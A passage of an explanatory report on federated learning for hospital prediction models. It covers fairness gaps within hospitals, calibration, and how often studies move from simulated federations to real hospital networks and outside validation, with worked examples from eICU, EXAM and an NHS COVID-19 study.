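A model can be calibrated on average at every hospital and still misstate risk for particular groups of patients. Suppose it overstates risk by 4 points for younger patients and understates it by 4 points for older ones, at two hospitals with equal numbers of each. The errors cancel out within each hospital, so correcting the model's intercept for each hospital changes nothing. If the model instead overstates everyone's risk at one hospital and understates everyone's at the other by the same amount, both age groups look calibrated across the federation, and correcting the intercepts removes the errors. A federation has to check each group within each hospital to tell these cases apart. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, a systematic review, found that 32 of 38 studies addressed fairness in some form, but only 19 addressed fairness between institutions.

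Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Impact of Personalization on Fairness in Federated Learning for Healthcare*, measured gaps between patient groups within hospitals. They predicted death in hospital from data on the first 24 or 48 hours in intensive care at 42 eICU hospitals, each with more than 100 deaths, and at 20 artificial clients made from MIMIC-IV. They compared local models, FedAvg and personalised models trained with Ditto.

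Their main measure is the equalised odds gap, which is the largest difference between any two groups in either the share of deaths the model flags or the share of survivors it wrongly flags. The table gives the average gap within a client, in percentage points, for predictions at 24 hours. The age groups are split at 63.

| | Local | FedAvg | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU: AUC | 0.779 | 0.817 | 0.820 |
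| Gap by race | 69.4 | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| Gap by gender | 18.9 | 11.9 | 11.6 |
| Gap by age | 26.7 | 15.0 | 15.9 |
| MIMIC-IV: AUC | 0.753 | 0.837 | 0.829 |
| Gap by race | 54.7 | 42.0 | 47.8 |
| Gap by gender | 11.0 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| Gap by age | 13.5 | 10.9 | 12.0 |

Joining the federation narrowed most gaps, but personalisation did not narrow them further. In eICU the differences between Ditto and FedAvg were not statistically significant. In the hospital with the largest gap, the local model relied more on recorded race than the other two did, which suggests it had learned a local pattern that other hospitals' data diluted.

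Wang and colleagues also report that personalisation narrowed the gaps at hospitals whose local models were more biased, but could widen them where local models were less biased. They found a similar pattern, though not a strong correlation, when they compared Ditto with FedAvg. They present this evidence in scatter plots without publishing coefficients, and chance could produce much the same pattern. Chance could also account for FedMAP's narrower spread between donation centres. The study does establish that results can improve on average while getting worse at some hospitals.

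The gaps are very uncertain. Each hospital tested its model on 15% of its patients, which could mean as few as 16 deaths split between several racial groups. If a group has only one death, the model flags either 0% or 100% of the deaths in it, and the reported gap is the largest difference between groups. The eICU gap by race came almost entirely from the share of deaths flagged, which is based on the smallest numbers. At 48 hours, FedAvg's gap was 12.4 points instead of 26.2, a large change for such a similar task.

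A small gap isn't always a good sign either, since a model that never raised an alarm would have no gap at all. A well-calibrated model will usually flag more of the older patients, both those who die and those who survive, because their risks really are higher. Hospitals that rely on the predicted risks therefore need to check calibration in each group as well.

Some differences between groups have little to do with federation. In *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications*, the pooled and federated models had similar strengths and weaknesses. Both did worse for heart, chest and brain surgery than for other operations. Performance differed between women and men at both Florida centres for sepsis, cardiovascular complications and blood clots, but only at one centre for kidney injury and death. It differed by race for death at both centres and for sepsis at one.

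Hospitals can combine their data to study a group that is small at each of them. *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee* (2026) sets intervals that aim for the same coverage in every group. In a synthetic test, it brought coverage close to the target in all four groups, while ordinary pooling left some below it. *FedCF* (2025) calculates that a federation of $K$ hospitals needs at least $2K/c$ calibration patients in each combination of group and relevant outcome to keep the difference in coverage between groups below a chosen limit $c$. For 20 hospitals and a limit of 5 percentage points, that is 800 patients per combination, however they are divided among the hospitals. But the result applies to the group across the whole federation, so its members at one hospital could still have much lower coverage.

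## Do the results hold in working hospital networks and at hospitals that took no part?

Most of the results so far come from archives that already held every hospital's records, so one computer could simulate the whole federation. Studies offer four levels of evidence about a working network:

1. Researchers split one database artificially on one machine, as with the MIMIC-IV care units.
2. They train on real records from separate institutions, but on one machine. The eICU studies belong here, and so does the 25-centre FedMAP study.
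3. Institutions train the model across their own servers, as Amsterdam and NHSBT did for iron deficiency. The three-region COVID-19 experiment also ran between servers in different cities.
4. Doctors use the model in care.

Santos and Keane (2026), in *Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare*, want every abstract to state such a level. Their scale has six levels, from training at a single institution to automatic training inside live clinical systems. Its main dividing line falls between the second and third levels described above. The scale grades how the training works, so even its top level doesn't imply that patients benefit.

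*The Potential of AI in Nursing Care* reports on a fall-risk model trained on two hospitals' records and describes its single-machine simulation as functionally equivalent to a distributed system. The arithmetic is the same because FedAvg computes the same average whether the updates come from one machine or several. But a real network also has to deliver every update, and nobody can look at all the data used to compute them.

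### How many studies reach a real network

Very few studies deploy federated models in working hospital networks. *Federated learning in healthcare* (Pitsik, Shishkin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 772 papers and found 25 real-world deployments, or 3.2%. Of the 68 studies reviewed in *Federated learning in cancer imaging* (Shi, Li and Cai, 2026), 34 split a dataset artificially, 32 simulated a federation of real sites and 6 trained across institutions, with some studies in more than one category.

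*Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* classifies 9 of 22 studies (41%) as real multi-site work. Its definition depends on whether the clients were independent institutions, so a study that divided a central registry by hospital could qualify. The 41% is therefore not comparable with the 3.2%.

According to Pitsik and colleagues, real deployments generally came close to the performance of pooled training. But a study can make that comparison only if the hospitals' records could also be pooled, and hospitals that can pool their records may be more alike than those that can't.

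Studies also rarely test models beyond the hospitals and period used for training. Of the 22 cardiovascular studies, six tested the model at sites outside the training group and one tested it on later patients. None described a complete plan for monitoring the model in use. *Federated Learning-Based Model for Predicting Mortality*, a meta-analysis, found that its included studies used only internal validation and warned that this often overstates performance.

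A study can test its models well or badly whether its federation is real or simulated. *Multicenter Privacy‐Preserving Federated Models for Predicting Postoperative Delirium and Acute Kidney Injury* only simulated its four-centre federation, but kept a separate external cohort for validation.

### EXAM at 20 institutions

EXAM, from 2021, was one of the first large health models trained in a real hospital network. It uses a chest X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results to predict how much oxygen support an emergency patient with COVID-19 symptoms will need 24 and 72 hours later. Twenty institutions on four continents trained it with FedAvg on 16,148 cases. The table gives average AUCs for the 24-hour prediction.

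| Model | Tested on the site's own patients | Tested on all sites' patients |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.795 | 0.667 |
| Shared | 0.920 | 0.920 |

The local models lost much of their accuracy at other institutions. The shared model also did well at three Massachusetts hospitals that had not helped train it, with an average AUC of 0.944 for 24-hour predictions and 0.924 for 72-hour predictions. At the largest of the three, it detected 95% of the patients who needed a ventilator or died within 24 hours.

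These three hospitals came under the same ethics board as several of the training hospitals, all in the Mass General Brigham network, so their practices may have been more similar than those of unrelated hospitals. Their data also only partly tested the model on later patients, because it ran from March 2020 to February 2021 and the training sites were still collecting cases in the summer of 2020.

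### A COVID-19 test in NHS hospitals

Soltan, Thakur and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test of both differences in *A scalable federated learning solution for secondary care using low-cost microcomputing*. They gave four NHS hospital groups each a Raspberry Pi, a computer costing £45 to £85, with the training software installed. Oxford, Birmingham and Portsmouth trained models to detect COVID-19 from vital signs and routine blood tests. Their data covered 130,941 patients who had either come to hospital before the pandemic or tested positive in its first wave.

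The researchers then tested the models on second-wave patients at Oxford, Portsmouth and Bedfordshire, which had not taken part in training. The table shows the AUCs.

| Hospital group | Logistic regression, local | Logistic regression, shared | Neural network, local | Neural network, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0.685 | 0.829 | 0.574 | 0.872 |
| Portsmouth | 0.731 | 0.865 | 0.622 | 0.876 |
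| Bedfordshire | – | 0.878 | – | 0.917 |

The gains over local training are very large, but the local models were probably undertrained. They appear to be the models from before the first round of averaging. If so, the local neural network had made at most 50 passes through its records, while the shared one had 150 rounds of up to 50 passes each. Local logistic regression would have had five passes, and the shared version 750. The local neural networks also did worse than local logistic regression, which may be another sign of undertraining.

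A weak local neural network can exaggerate the benefit of joining a federation even without such a difference in training. In Wichmann and colleagues' study of 21 Brazilian hospitals, federation raised the average AUC for predicting COVID-19 deaths by 0.060 with a neural network but by 0.002 with logistic regression. The significant gains were mostly in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients.

The Bedfordshire result doesn't depend on the local models. The test had an AUC of 0.917 (confidence interval 0.893 to 0.942) there, on 1,183 patients from a later period and a new hospital group. An earlier version, which the team developed on centralised data, scored 0.881 in a comparable evaluation.

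The alarm threshold was less reliable than the ranking. Soltan and colleagues set it to detect 85% of infections, but the shared network detected 80.8% at Oxford, 77.2% at Portsmouth and 89.7% at Bedfordshire. At Portsmouth it missed about 339 of 1,488 infected patients, compared with the 223 it would have missed at the target rate. One reason may be that second-wave patients differed from first-wave ones. Another possible cause is that each training hospital chose its threshold using its local model and then applied it to the averaged one.

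### Other hospitals and later patients

The cardiovascular review describes several more tests outside the training group. In one, three sites trained models to detect hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. Outside those sites, the shared model's AUCs were 0.90 to 0.96, compared with 0.79 to 0.82 for single-site models. In another, five Chinese hospitals trained a model to predict death within 30 days of a pulmonary embolism. Its AUC was 0.835 in a test that included hospitals left out of training.

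A study of 16 Dutch hospitals also checked calibration at hospitals outside the training group. Its models predicted death within 30 days of a catheter-based heart-valve replacement. The shared model had an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.65 for local models and 0.68 for the pooled model, but its calibration varied between the outside hospitals.

The one cardiovascular study that tested on later patients gives a less favourable result. Two Korean hospitals trained a shared model for emergency triage, with a reported AUC of 0.896, compared with 0.910 for the local model. How the two models compared varied by outcome and hospital. Both hospitals probably had large local datasets, since the confidence intervals were narrow, so they may have had little to gain from sharing.

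A federated model may even work better at new sites than a pooled one. *Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings* found that both of its federated models did better than the pooled model at health facilities outside the training group. The researchers suspect that noisier averaging keeps a model from fitting the training sites too closely. If so, a better-regularised pooled model might have done as well. This is second-level evidence, because the researchers could train a pooled model only by having all the records together.

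### What a simulation leaves out

*The MICCAI Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) Challenge 2024* (2025) compared aggregation methods for outlining brain tumours in a simulated federation. It lists what the simulation omitted, including dropped connections, delayed updates, hardware failures and the work of coordinating institutions. In real networks, Soltan and colleagues had to restart training when connections dropped, and the number of institutions in each EXAM run depended partly on which could connect.

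When a hospital misses a training round, the average changes. In the earlier lactate example, the shared weight was 0.54 with all three hospitals, but it would be 0.75 without the largest. Occasional random absences mostly add noise, but if the same poorly equipped hospitals keep dropping out, the model will increasingly fit the other hospitals' patients instead of theirs.

A late update can do more damage than a missing one. In the example of the two hospitals with optima of 0 and 10 and ten local steps per round, the shared value may have reached 6 when an update arrives that B calculated when the value was still 0. If the server adds this old change to the current model, the value becomes 9.0, whereas a fresh update would have given 6.0. A server can discard old updates or give them less weight, but then slow hospitals have less influence.

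A number of training rounds that worked in simulation may be wrong for a real network. *Federated Deep Learning for Privacy-Preserving Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction* (2026) trained a model across two population cohorts and compared its progress with training on one cohort split artificially. Training progressed differently in the two cases, and the researchers suggest stopping rules that adapt to each run.

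### Errors that nobody can inspect centrally

Strange results are harder to investigate in a federation than with pooled records, because the server receives only parameters and summary scores and an analyst there cannot inspect the underlying data. A faulty dataset can then resemble an unusual group of patients. Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues (2026) give an example from their own open-source platform in *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP*. A mistake in the image processing fed a model sideways radiographs, which lowered every score but produced no error message.

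Units can cause the same kind of problem. A creatinine of 1 mg/dL is 88 µmol/L, so a hospital that exports µmol/L when the model expects mg/dL gives its local model values that are 88 times too large. Rescaling by the hospital's own mean and standard deviation would cancel the error but, as with FedBN, would also remove real differences between hospitals. The EXAM team rescaled every site's values with statistics from one hospital group, which preserves real differences but also preserves unit errors. Hospitals can catch many errors by running agreed checks locally, for example on the range of each test's values and the share of missing values, and sharing only the results.

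Researchers have to plan some analyses before they see the results. Soltan and colleagues had to choose their subgroup analyses in advance because the hospitals returned only model weights and evaluation results. The EXAM researchers could study individual failures at their largest outside test hospital but not at most training sites.

### When practice changes after training

A trained model still reflects how doctors treated patients when its data were collected. EXAM's training labels were based on the oxygen that patients received, and early in the pandemic many patients received high-flow oxygen as a precaution. Once doctors became more selective, the same patient would get a different label, even if the disease had not changed.

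*Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2026) therefore recommends monitoring after deployment, keeping records of every model version and having a way to return to an earlier one. Each hospital could do a simple form of monitoring without sharing patient records by regularly reporting how many deaths the model predicted and how many occurred. If the model predicts 100 deaths among 1,000 patients and 130 occur, the excess is about three times the standard error, which is a good reason to investigate. This check would take much longer to detect a problem at a small hospital.

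After retraining, each hospital would have to test the new version on its own recent patients before replacing the old one.

### What a common data model can fix

A common data model gives every hospital the same tables, names and codes. With OMOP, a widely used model, a researcher can write a single query to select patients and run it at every site. Garcia-Dias and colleagues report that a new project on FLIP needs little more than that query and the training program at hospitals that are already connected. Soltan and colleagues did the equivalent by hand, using a data dictionary that listed the names and units for each hospital to use.

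This removes differences in how hospitals store a fact, if each hospital maps its records correctly. It can't restore a detail that staff never entered, such as the type of diabetes. It also doesn't change who gets a test or what the result means. A ferritin result would have the same code in Amsterdam and at the English donation centres but would still mean something different.

Burkhart and colleagues studied three American health systems whose records were all in one format designed for intensive care, but they still name transfer between sites as the main open problem.

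### Networks in late 2026

The number of hospitals that have installed a platform says little about how many have trained a model with it. Garcia-Dias and colleagues separate the two:

| Network | Sites with the platform | Published federated training |
|---|---|---|
| FeTS, six continents | 71 | 71 sites, 6,314 brain-tumour cases |
| RACOON, Germany | 38 university hospitals | 6 sites, 582 lung scans |
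| CODA, Quebec | 8 hospitals | Simulation with MIMIC data |
| FLA³, the platform behind the FedMAP studies | 5 institutions | 2 live sites; 25 centres simulated |
| FLIP, Britain and Thailand | 2 | 2 sites, synthetic chest X-rays |

The two largest live runs, FeTS and RACOON, trained models to outline tumours or lung disease on scans. They show that hospitals can train models together at scale, but scans don't have the irregular timing and missing tests of intensive-care records.

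Hospital networks also depend on software that may stop being maintained, which is a problem for a hospital that expects to retrain its model in three years. Of the eight general federated-learning engines that Garcia-Dias and colleagues examined, four are no longer viable as open-source projects. The public code for FeTS has been inactive since 2023 and CODA's since 2025. Garcia-Dias and colleagues are promoting their own platform, but anyone can check these dates in the public repositories.

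DataTools4Heart, a European cardiology project, is at an earlier stage. In September 2026, ICT&health's *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform* reported that seven hospitals in seven countries were testing its platform with real clinical data. The team has changed its import tools to catch coding errors sooner and is comparing ways to handle missing values. The project aims to let researchers train models and analyse records across the hospitals, including information from clinical notes in several languages. The article gives no accuracy results.

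Canada's network is also still in development, according to the Digital Health Discovery Platform's *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action*, from October 2026. Its central hub will show researchers which tables each hospital holds, how many records they contain and what dates they cover. Each hospital then decides whether to approve a project. The information in the hub is enough to find suitable partners, but researchers couldn't tell from it whether a table uses the wrong units.
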